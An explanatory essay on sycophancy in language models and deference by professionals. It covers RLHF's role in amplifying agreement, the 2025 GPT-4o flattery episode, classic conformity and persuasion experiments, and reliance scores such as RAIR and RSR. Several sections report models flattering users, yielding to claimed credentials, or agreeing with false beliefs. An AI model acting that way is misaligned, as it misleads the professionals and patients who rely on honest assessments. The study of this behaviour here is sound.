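# Do professionals keep their own judgment when a language model pushes back?

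## Professionals, language models and two directions of influence

Physicians, analysts, consultants and other professionals increasingly ask language models to check their assessments. A language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to text; Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all run on such models. The professional and the model can each influence the other. The model's answer may lean towards what the professional already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy, or the professional may give way to the model, which is deference.

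In an invented case, a hospital physician sees a man of 58 with sudden breathlessness and chest pain that sharpens when he breathes in. She writes "pulmonary embolism", a blood clot in the lung, in her notes. Then she describes the case to a language model, gives her diagnosis and asks for comment. The reply argues for pneumonia because the patient has a mild fever and a raised white cell count. She then mentions for the first time that his left calf is swollen, and adds that clots in the lung usually start in the leg. The model may agree that embolism is now the more likely diagnosis, or it may restate the case for pneumonia at greater length.

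Influence can enter at four points here, and the first is the order in which the physician and the model give their views. The physician put her diagnosis into the question, so even the model's first answer had her opinion as an input. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found that models shown a clinician's reasoning moved their own lists of diagnoses towards it, even when instructed to do their own analysis. The paper calls this content steering. It is hard to spot because the clinician's ideas come back looking like the product of independent work. If the model had answered first, the physician might have read the patient's signs with pneumonia already in mind. Her note protects against that because it records the assessment she made before seeing the model's view.

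The model's reply can also influence the physician, through a new fact, a better argument, or only confidence and courtesy. She then decides whether to revise the diagnosis. Her belief afterwards may differ from what she decided. She might change the chart to end the discussion and still think the patient has an embolism, or she might come to believe the diagnosis is pneumonia and carry that belief to her next patient. Social psychologists call the first outcome compliance and the second acceptance.

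### When agreement is sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants to hear rather than to the evidence. Much agreement is not sycophantic. If the model changes its diagnosis to embolism because the physician mentions a swollen calf, it has responded to a relevant finding. But if it would have changed its diagnosis just as readily had the physician written only "I don't think so", the finding did not influence its answer.

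Researchers cannot tell from one transcript which of these happened, so they vary the conversation and hold the facts constant. For example, Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models endorse a counterargument more often when a user raises it as an objection than when the models judge both answers side by side. The argument is the same in both settings, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

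### How training can reward agreement

Part of the explanation is probably how developers train models. Once a model can produce fluent text, developers commonly refine it by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns from those choices to score new answers. The developers then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the scores reflect that preference and training passes it on to the language model, even if nobody asked for flattery.

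Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave early evidence for this. They analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a data set published by the AI developer Anthropic and found that matching the user's views was one of the better predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, as no single feature of an answer changed its probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People in the same data set also tended to prefer truthful answers.

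A modest leaning can still grow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions. Take a question in which the user holds a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model agrees with it before this stage of training. When training pushes only lightly towards high scores, the change in that probability is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

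where β is the strength of the push. Agreement with the false belief rises if agreeing answers score better on average. The middle term says where the rise will be large. For a model that already agrees half the time it equals 0.25, and for one that agrees 2% of the time it is about 0.02, so a model with a firm answer of its own barely moves. Under a stronger push the averages stop being a safe guide, because a few agreeable answers with very high scores can dominate the result.

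In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering and readier to validate users' doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", though its early view was that several changes had together caused the shift.

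More recent work places less of the blame on human raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. In three large collections of human ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The gap was often widest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

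They also found two other sources of pressure to agree. Developers now often have a language model rate answers using a written rubric, and a rubric for a value that sounds harmless can reward agreement. One model-written rubric for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that "validate their views". Training a small model on rubrics of this kind produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training on rubrics that favoured the opposite value. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, so the result shows that the effect can occur but gives little indication of how common it is. The second source requires no training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

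Human ratings may still matter, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the ratings but did not train a model on them, and Shapira and colleagues show how a small gap in scores can become a larger one in behaviour.

### When taking advice becomes deference

Deference is adopting the model's view because the model holds it, beyond what its evidence or arguments warrant. The definition includes this limit because taking advice from a good source is usually sensible. Philosophers disagree about how far people should rely on such advice. Defenders of "preemption" hold that someone who recognises a reliably better judge should replace their own reasons with that judge's verdict, because mixing in weaker reasons can only lower accuracy.

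Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this for AI systems. Their reasoning is often opaque, and a good track record can make users assume that the system has already considered everything they know. On Lange's alternative, the system's verdict joins the person's own reasons as one more reason, possibly a heavy one. Lange uses "deference" more broadly than the definition above and thinks it justified by default where a system has a well-established advantage. The default lapses in four situations:

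- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- the system shows bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the user holds evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The swollen calf belongs under the last of these, at least until the physician mentions it. If she then drops embolism without asking whether pneumonia can account for the calf, she has deferred. But if the model's reply cites an old knee operation that she had overlooked in the patient's history, and she changes her mind because it explains the swelling, an argument has persuaded her, regardless of who made it.

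Sycophancy can also lead to deference within the same conversation. Suppose the model abandons its diagnosis of pneumonia at the physician's first objection, even though the objection is weak. She takes the reply as confirmation from a second source and stops looking for other causes, so she is deferring to what is largely her own opinion.

A language model's agreeable tone doesn't reliably show whether it is following the user's judgment or changing it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that when management consultants challenged GPT-4's answers, it responded with apologies and flattery while defending its original conclusion more forcefully. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a model that mostly argued for people's first leanings still moved their choices away from those leanings on average.

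### Independence is not accuracy

Suppose a scan now settles the case. If it shows a clot, the physician was right to keep her diagnosis of embolism, and switching to pneumonia would have been a harmful reversal, meaning a change from a correct initial assessment to an incorrect final one. If it shows clear arteries and an infected lung, the model's answer was right and she was wrong to keep hers. In both cases, her notes would show the same retention, which means keeping the initial assessment after the exchange.

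In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review how experimenters measure two errors people make with AI advice. They describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They use a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Neither accuracy nor agreement with the model measures that ability. A physician who accepts every suggestion from a model that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, perhaps more often than she would be alone. But she has exercised no judgment, and she will repeat the model's errors on the kinds of cases it handles badly. A colleague who never changes an answer has perfect retention but gains nothing from the model. Useful scores therefore treat accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice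 as separate errors, as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do.

Professionals risk keeping their own judgment when they should change it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research suggesting that experts tend to discount even superior recommendations, while novices follow poor ones too easily. In one example, experienced radiologists dismissed AI advice and were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. An experiment that counted every retained answer as a success would include cases where a professional wrongly rejected good advice.

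Models have the same trade-off. Lopez and colleagues describe some as "conformist", meaning they accept a clinician's argument whether it is right or wrong, and others as "dogmatic", meaning they resist good corrections along with bad ones. A physician gains little if a developer eliminates sycophancy by making a model that cannot take new clinical findings, such as a swollen calf, into account.

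### What sets professionals apart

A professional has training and first-hand access to the case. A physician, for example, has examined the patient, while the model has only her description. She therefore has better grounds than a layperson for holding out against the model, but her stated profession also changes how the model treats her. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that, in repeated exchanges about medical claims, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. Giving a physician's word some extra weight is reasonable, but the measure counts cases in which the medical claim was false, so a credential can make the model less likely to correct an expert's error.

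Professionals also answer for the result. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that license physicians in the United States, says in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that physicians remain responsible when they use AI. They should have a rationale for following a system's recommendation, and following it without one may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. When they depart from a recommendation, they should document why and be ready to defend the choice if the patient comes to harm.

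The guidance requires physicians to use judgment whether they agree or disagree with the tool, but disagreeing may feel like the greater burden. A physician who expects to write a justification only when she disagrees has a small but constant incentive to agree. The rules are still developing. FSMB (2026) has formed a workgroup to build on the 2024 guidance, with particular attention to tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision.

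Accountants have a similar duty. Their international ethics code now lists automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of an automated system's recommendations, as a threat to objectivity. Buttery (2026) writes in *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI* that accountants therefore cannot delegate professional responsibility to a machine.

Independence also matters beyond its effect on any single answer, because other people rely on the professional's signature. A colleague who reads the physician's signed report, or an investor who reads an auditor's signed opinion, takes it as the judgment of someone who looked at the case and reached their own conclusion. If the report agrees with a model's output, the reader may count two opinions. But if the physician followed the model, or the model echoed the physician, there is only one, and the reader can't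 tell from the report. Even when the diagnosis is correct, the reader then has less evidence for it than a signed report would normally provide.

Most of the experiments test the general public, so they can only partly show how professionals behave. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices.

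## How social psychology measures conformity and persuasion

When a physician changes "pulmonary embolism" to "pneumonia" after a language model objects, her notes show the change but not its cause. Social psychologists have studied why people change their judgments since the 1930s, mostly by placing them among others who disagree. They distinguish conformity, a shift towards others' position whether or not they give reasons, from persuasion, a change of belief or attitude caused by a message. A model that disputes a diagnosis at length could cause both at once. The classic procedures are still useful for studying this, but most were designed for influence that comes from a group of people.

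### Sherif's moving light

A stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move because the viewer has nothing to compare its position with. Muzafer Sherif used this illusion in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935) to examine judgments that have no visible right answer. He told participants that a light would move and asked them to press a key when it did. The light disappeared two seconds later, and they estimated in inches how far it had travelled. Each person gave 100 estimates in a session. People who judged alone each settled into a personal range. Among 19 participants, individual medians ranged from about a third of an inch to more than nine and a half inches.

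Sherif then had people judge aloud in twos and threes. In one pair who had first judged alone, the medians started 6.8 inches apart, and the gap fell to 1.5, 0.4 and 0.3 inches over three joint sessions. Other pairs began together, agreed almost at once and largely kept their shared standard when each later judged alone. They converged more closely than people who had started alone. Sherif inferred that a group influences someone less if they have already made sense of the situation, which is an early argument for writing down an initial assessment before consulting a model.

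A 1937 follow-up, *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, comes closer to a conversation with a model because the influence came from one person. Sherif paired each of seven participants with a partner who secretly kept their own estimates within an inch of a target. The target rose by an inch per pair, from 2 inches to 8. The participants' medians rose in the same order, which would happen by chance about once in 5,000 tries. Some participants moved even closer to the target when they later made estimates alone, including the one with the 8-inch target, whose median went from 7.4 inches to 7.8. Several participants said that their partner had not influenced them.

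In the moving-light task, people give a numerical estimate at each stage, so researchers can measure how far each person's estimate shifted. Scores such as weight on advice also measure this kind of shift. The task can't show whether the shift was an improvement, because the light never moved. It also relies on both parties looking at the same thing, whereas a language model usually has only what the physician has typed.

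### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch doubted that people would conform readily when the right answer was plain to see. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) seated a student with a group who were secretly working with the experimenter. The experimenter showed them a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. Everyone answered aloud in turn, with the student next to last. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others unanimously chose a line that was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. They gave no reasons, and Asch had told them not to argue or look surprised, so the procedure measures conformity with almost no persuasion.

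The 123 students gave a wrong answer in 36.8% of those 12 critical rounds. A comparison group of 37 people, who judged without hearing anyone else, erred less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never erred, and slightly more than a quarter erred at least eight times. When Asch ran 36 critical rounds with 19 students, the error rate was 37.6% and did not rise significantly from the first third to the last.

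Asch counted errors and never asked participants for an initial assessment. He could infer it because nearly everyone in the comparison group, answering alone, judged the lines correctly. When competent physicians disagree about a diagnosis, a comparison group can't show what a particular physician would have concluded alone, so an experiment with professionals has to record each person's first answer.

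The number of opponents matters too. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) reported that students facing a single opponent erred only 3.6% of the time. The rate rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, and larger majorities added little. One truthful ally cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level. These figures suggest that a lone model would hardly move anyone on a task as clear as Asch's. But a lone partner was enough to shift people's estimates of the moving light, probably because they had so little else to go on. Many professional judgments fall somewhere between the two tasks, and the harder ones are closer to the moving-light task.

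The number of opponents also means less when they are language models. A physician may treat one model as a digest of the whole medical literature, and so give it more weight than one dissenting student. If she asks three models trained on much the same text, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who each judged independently.

Later experiments have replicated Asch's result, at a somewhat lower level. In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) combined 133 line-judgment experiments with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, or 25% in the experiments that strictly followed Asch's procedure. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in countries whose culture puts the group before the individual. Bond and Smith included only experiments with a majority of at least two people and excluded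 those in which participants wrote down an answer first, so their averages don't apply directly to a professional who has an answer on record and faces a single source.

Participants in most of these experiments lost nothing by being wrong. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, tested whether money would change the result. They seated each of 210 participants at the University of Bern with five confederates, and paid about half of the participants one Swiss franc per correct answer. The error rate was 33% without payment and 25% with it. Although the payment was small, the difference suggests that some people yield because they lose nothing by being wrong.

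Higher stakes may increase conformity when the task is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues (1996), in which 90 people identified figures they had seen briefly while two confederates gave wrong answers. A prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half on the easy version and increased it on the hard one. The groups were small, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who badly wants to be right and cannot tell what is right has more reason to rely on others. A physician with a difficult case is in that position, so high stakes do not guarantee that she will keep her own judgment.

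### Crutchfield's booths

Asch needed a roomful of trained actors for each participant. Richard Crutchfield (1955) did without actors by seating participants in separate booths and showing each one answers that supposedly came from the others. The experimenter controlled those answers, so everyone in the session was a real subject. Both methods measure the answer a person gives after being shown a false consensus, but Crutchfield's participants did not see or hear the others answer.

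Crutchfield also used false majorities to study opinions. By Franzen and Mader's account, 19% of people who answered alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who saw a false majority in favour. Franzen and Mader found effects of similar size face to face. When confederates said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed that they should, compared with 29% when the confederates said no. Across five political questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Because opinions have no correct answer, these results show influence but not error. The same holds for professional questions with more than one defensible option.

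A booth with a panel of signals resembles a chat window more than Asch's classroom does. It is unclear whether people conform less without an audience. Bond and Smith expected less conformity in experiments where the majority could not learn the participant's answer, but they found no significant difference. But the booth experiments depend on participants believing that the signals come from real people, whereas language model users know that they do not come from a person. They also receive a paragraph of argument instead of a bare answer.

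### Two reasons to yield

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) thought that earlier experimenters had not distinguished between two kinds of influence. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, they defined informational influence as accepting what others say as evidence about reality, and normative influence as the pull to meet others' expectations, for example to avoid ridicule. A student who thinks "they can probably see better from there" is responding to informational influence, while one who thinks "I'll look foolish" is responding to normative influence.

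To separate them, they ran Asch's task with 101 students and varied the social pressure. Each student could make up to 24 errors in the direction of the majority. Students made 7.1 on average when they sat face to face with three confederates, and 5.9 when they sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. In another version with partitions, the experimenters told students that they were a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. Errors rose to 12.5 even though the prize was for accuracy, and seven of the 15 students in that version mentioned feeling obligated to the others.

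Deutsch and Gerard also had some students commit to an answer before they saw anyone else's. Some wrote it on a pad that they wiped clean after each round, some on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, and some on a signed sheet that they handed in.

| First answer | Errors behind partitions | Errors face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Not written down | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Written on a pad, then wiped | 3.9 | not tested |
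| Written on an unsigned sheet | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Written on a signed sheet | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Writing on the private pad also helped, though less than writing on paper. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the unsigned sheet worked as well as the signed one because students felt others could still read it.

In a test of professionals, asking a physician to record her diagnosis before she sees the model's view makes her more likely to keep it, so the measurement changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Commitment reduced the students' errors only because their first answers were nearly always right. A physician who commits to a wrong diagnosis may hold on to it just as firmly.

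Deutsch and Gerard wrote that if a trusted measuring instrument contradicted someone's judgment of two lines, its effect could "hardly be called a normative influence except in the most indirect sense". An experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018) fits that view. People did a line task alongside three small humanoid robots that gave wrong answers. Adults who conformed to human confederates did not conform to the robots, although children aged seven to nine did.

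The robots gave answers without arguing for them, and the task was easy. A language model converses, apologises and gives compliments, so a user may feel some of the obligations of ordinary conversation. Normative pressure can also come from other people. If a hospital has bought the system and expects staff to use it, a physician may go along with its answer because of what her employer will think.

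Some recent studies that invoke Asch put language models in the student's place, so they bear on how readily a model gives way to a reported consensus, not on how readily a professional gives way to a model. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), each model answers a multiple-choice question after reading that seven previous participants all chose the same wrong option. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' conformity grew with the number of other participants up to five and changed little between five and ten, which resembles the levelling-off Asch saw in people.

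### Separating compliance from acceptance

A person's public answer doesn't establish what they believe. When Asch interviewed his students afterwards, some who had yielded said they thought the majority was right, while others said they had gone along to avoid spoiling the results. A few who never yielded had come to believe the majority was right but felt obliged to report what they saw. All the students who yielded underestimated how often they had yielded, which is a reason not to rely on people's own accounts of their independence.

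Experimenters therefore ask the question again later, when the source of influence is absent and won't see the answer. A person who returns to their first answer was probably only complying, while one who keeps the new answer has probably accepted it. By this test, people in the moving-light experiment accepted the group's standard, since they kept using it in later sessions alone.

Privacy is hard to achieve, however. Asch let 14 students write their answers down while the majority still spoke aloud, and the error rate fell to 12.5%. But 13 of the students assumed the experimenter would compare their sheet with the others' answers.

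A physician has no reason to fear ridicule from a language model, but she may be concerned about how other people will judge her answer, since the hospital may keep the conversation and her colleagues will read the chart. Closing the chat window before asking her again doesn't remove that concern. To make the retest private, researchers have to assure her that neither her employer nor her colleagues will see the second answer.

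The timing of the retest also matters. *Verbal report and judgment of an unstructured stimulus* cites experiments in which people who had formed a standard together in the dark room still held to it when judging alone 28 days later and, in work by Rohrer and colleagues (1954), a year later.

A more recent experiment found that conformity lasted a much shorter time. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, asked Chinese students to rate the attractiveness of faces and, after each rating, showed them a peer group's supposed rating. The Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days* reports that the students rated 280 faces on an eight-point scale, and that the supposed average of 200 other students differed from the participant's rating three times out of four. Participants then rated the faces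 again after one day, three days, seven days or three months. Their ratings had moved towards the group's after one and three days, but the effect had gone after seven.

The two tasks differ in ways that could explain the gap. In the dark room, people started with no standard and formed one over hundreds of judgments. The students rating faces already had their own tastes and saw one number per face. A physician's exchange with a model about a familiar kind of case may be more like the face-rating task, whereas a new kind of case could leave her with a lasting standard. These retests also depend on the group being absent. A model is still available the next morning, so researchers measuring what lasted must also find out whether the participant consulted it again.

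### Measuring persuasion

Persuasion research measures how a message changes people's opinions. In the basic design, participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, read or hear an argument, and then rate their agreement again. A comparison group rates the statement twice without the argument, because ratings drift on their own.

Some experiments combine a message with group pressure. Mallinson and Hatemi, in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, credit Kenneth Hardy with an early version in which six confederates gave their opinions on divorce and their reasons for them. In Mallinson and Hatemi's own experiment, 58 people stated a view on a local political issue. Some then read information that contradicted their view, and 8% of them changed their minds. Others discussed the issue face to face in a group for 30 to 45 minutes, and 38% of them changed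 their minds. The sample is small, and discussion brings new arguments as well as social pressure, so the difference can't be attributed to pressure alone. A language model falls between the two conditions because it provides written information but also responds to what the person says.

Scales that measure opinion before and after a message work best when everyone receives the same message. A language model writes a different message for each user and may adapt it to the view the user has just stated, so two physicians whose ratings change by the same amount may have read quite different arguments. Researchers can fix the model's position and script its replies, which makes the exchange somewhat less realistic, or let it respond freely and analyse what it wrote.

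Scales of agreement also miss changes in confidence, so researchers ask separately how certain people are of their attitude. A physician who keeps her diagnosis but drops from 90% to 60% certain has been influenced, and she may now order a scan she would otherwise have skipped. People can also become more certain of their original view after a challenge, as Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty (2002) found among those who believed they had resisted a strong argument. With a sycophantic model, this added certainty can be misleading, because the challenge may never have been serious.

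The elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1970s and 1980s, explains why the same message persuades people in different ways. "Elaboration" means thinking through the arguments. Good arguments persuade people who are motivated and able to do this, while other people rely on cues such as the source's expertise or the sheer number of arguments. The theory also predicts that attitudes changed through careful thought last longer and better resist later counterarguments.

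Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman (1981) told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam. The students heard strong or weak arguments for it, which the experimenters attributed either to an expert commission or to a high-school class. Some students believed the exam would start the next year, and others believed it was ten years away. Those who expected it the next year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the rest responded mainly to the supposed expertise of the source.

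By this account, a professional should judge a model's argument on its merits, since she has the knowledge and a reason to do so. But she may be tired, short of time or outside her specialty. The experiment also relied on keeping arguments separate from cues, which is difficult with a model because fluent prose, correct terminology and a long list of considerations are both part of the argument and signs of expertise. A model can produce them as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. An experimenter can separate the effect of the argument from that of the cues by presenting the same conclusion with strong reasons, with weak reasons of equal length, or with no reasons.

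In the early 1960s, William McGuire studied how people could learn to resist persuasion. He chose beliefs that people rarely hear questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments supporting the belief. Others read weak arguments against it together with refutations. When participants later read a stronger attack, the second group held on to the belief better, even when the attack used arguments they had not seen before. McGuire compared this to a vaccine and called it inoculation.

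Inoculating the physician might mean having her read a few plausible but flawed objections to her diagnosis, with rebuttals, before she opens the conversation. McGuire's attack was a fixed text, but a model can answer her rebuttal with another objection, so resistance to a single message may overstate how well she would resist persuasion in a conversation. Inoculation also protects a belief whether or not it is true. If the patient does have pneumonia, inoculation would make the physician harder to correct.

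Persuasion researchers also use delayed retests, and have found that influence does not always fade. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave people articles from trustworthy or untrustworthy sources and tested their opinions again four weeks later. Agreement with the untrustworthy sources had grown, apparently because people remembered the claims but no longer connected them with their sources. A physician who rejects a model's argument about pneumonia today could likewise recall it next month as something she knows, and an experiment that tested her only during the conversation would miss that change.

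## How to score a change of answer after advice

In most experiments on advice, a person answers a question, receives advice and answers again. Researchers call this design the judge-advisor system, where the judge is the person who makes the decision. *On the Effectiveness of Imperfect Weighting in Advice Taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) traces it to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. In the classic version, the judge estimates an unknown quantity, sees the advisor's independent estimate and gives a final estimate. Researchers take the difference between the judge's two answers as the effect of the advice.

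The design is easy to use with AI advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction about them and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted and rated their confidence again. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer before showing the AI's advice. When a physician writes "pneumonia" after a model suggests it, researchers need that first answer to tell whether the physician would have written it anyway.

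A conversation with a language model fits the design less well. If the physician includes her diagnosis in the question, the model's advice is no longer independent of it. The advice is also harder to score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that studies of AI advice have typically used systems that predict a single label, so researchers could measure reliance by whether people accepted the label. A language model's reply has many parts. The physician might reject the model's diagnosis of pneumonia but order the chest X-ray it recommended, and a score based only on the diagnosis would show no influence.

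### Weight on advice

When the answer is a number, the usual score is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the physician puts the probability of an embolism at 80%, the model's estimate is 40%, and she settles on 70%. Her weight on advice is (70 − 80) / (40 − 80), or 0.25, which means she moved a quarter of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully.

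People usually give advice less weight than their own first answer. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the average weight commonly given to advice at 0.2 to 0.3. Yaniv (2012) describes one explanation, that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's. If that is right, people should discount advice less when a language model explains its reasons at length than when they see only a number.

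Discounting advice loses a judge little accuracy when the adviser is equally accurate, but much more when the adviser is far better. Suppose neither tends to err in one direction and their errors are unrelated. If they are equally accurate on average, giving both estimates equal weight halves the judge's expected squared error, while a weight of only 0.3 on the advice reduces it to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 of its original size. If the adviser's expected squared error is a quarter of the judge's, the best weight on the advice is 0.8, which reduces the judge's error to 0.20 of its original size, while a weight of 0.3 reduces it only to 0.51. None of this holds if the adviser is a model that picked up its estimate from the physician it is advising, because the two then share their errors and averaging them gains little.

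The weight people give to advice is usually 0.2 to 0.3, but it varies. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, names task difficulty as a major influence. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revised forecasts after seeing a recommendation, and the estimated weights were 0.65 for a company's AI and 0.55 for either a personal AI or a human expert. When participants saw both AI recommendations, the two together received 0.65, so a second adviser hardly reduced the weight people gave to their own forecast. Yaniv reports the same pattern for human advice, with two, four or eight opinions receiving about the same total weight.

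The formula divides by zero if the model's estimate matches the physician's initial 80%. It can also produce extreme weights when the two estimates are close. If the model's estimate is 78% and the physician lowers hers from 80% to 75%, her weight on advice is 2.5, although she moved only five points. If the model's estimate is 40% and she responds by raising hers to 90%, the weight is −0.25.

Researchers choose their own rules for handling these cases. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also reports a version that excludes cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast, then raises negative scores to 0 and lowers scores above 1 to 1. In that version, the personal AI's weight is 0.41 and the human expert's is 0.44, compared with 0.55 for both under the other method. Differences between experiments can therefore reflect how each team handled these cases. Raising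 negative scores to 0 also hides a difference that matters in a study of pushback, because a physician who moved further from the advice gets the same score as one who ignored it.

An average of sound individual scores can still mislead. Suppose seven of ten physicians ignore the model and three adopt its estimate whole. Their average weight is 0.3. Ten physicians who each move three-tenths of the way to the model's estimate have the same average, though none of them adopted it whole. Himmelstein and Budescu address this by modelling two steps. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, and those who compromise then choose how far to move. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) likewise separates how often people changed their answer from how far they moved when they did. AI advice prompted changes more often than human advice in tasks about art, cities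 and census data, but less often in a task about sarcasm.

### Answers that are right or wrong

When the answer is a category, such as a diagnosis, researchers record whether the initial answer, the advice and the final answer were each right, which gives eight possible outcomes. They cannot measure how far a physician moved toward the advice, because there is no scale between diagnoses such as embolism and pneumonia.

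| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Shared right answer kept |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Shared right answer dropped |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong advice resisted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful reversal |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Error corrected |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correction rejected |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right answer found despite the advice |
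| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error kept |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, score only the four outcomes in which either the person or the AI was right at the start, but not both. If the physician and the model both say "embolism" and she keeps it, nobody can tell whether she relied on the model or on herself. The remaining outcomes give two scores, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

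RAIR = errors corrected / (errors corrected + corrections rejected)

RSR = wrong advice resisted / (wrong advice resisted + harmful reversals)

RAIR and RSR should both be as close to 100% as possible. Simpler measures mix cases where switching was an improvement with cases where it was a mistake. For example, the "switch fraction", which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out alongside RAIR and RSR, is the share of all disagreements in which people switched to the system's answer.

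In an invented example of how the scores work, a group of physicians makes 100 diagnoses, each a choice between two conditions. Before seeing the model's advice, they are right in 70 cases, and the model is right in 80. Both are right in 60 cases, only the model in 20, only the physicians in 10, and neither in 10. In one version of the experiment, the model gives only its diagnosis, and in a second it adds a persuasive explanation. The physicians never change an answer that the model agrees with.

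| Invented counts | Diagnosis alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 20 | 8 (RAIR 40%) | 16 (RAIR 80%) |
| Wrong advice resisted, out of 10 | 9 (RSR 90%) | 5 (RSR 50%) |
| Harmful reversals | 1 | 5 |
| Right final answers, out of 100 | 77 | 81 |

The explanation raises accuracy by four points but makes harmful reversals five times as common. Accuracy rises because the model has twice as many chances to correct the physicians as to mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) apply both scores to physicians answering dermatology questions. They warn that average accuracy can improve in this way while the more dangerous error becomes more common.

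Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. By that standard, the version with the explanation passes, since 81 is higher than the model's 80, and the version without it fails. A hospital might still hesitate, because four more patients would lose a correct diagnosis that their physician had already made. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a more demanding benchmark, the accuracy of someone who combines the person's first answers with the AI's recommendations as well as possible. Researchers can calculate it only if they recorded the first answers.

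### Willingness and discernment

RAIR and RSR are most informative when read together. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad and gives way in 30% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%. If they give way 80% of the time, the scores will be about 80% and 20%. When there are two possible answers, such a person's scores add up to 100% however often they follow advice, and only a higher total indicates an ability to tell right advice from wrong. In the invented example, the total is 130% with or without the explanation, so the explanation made the physicians more willing to follow the model but no better at judging when they should.

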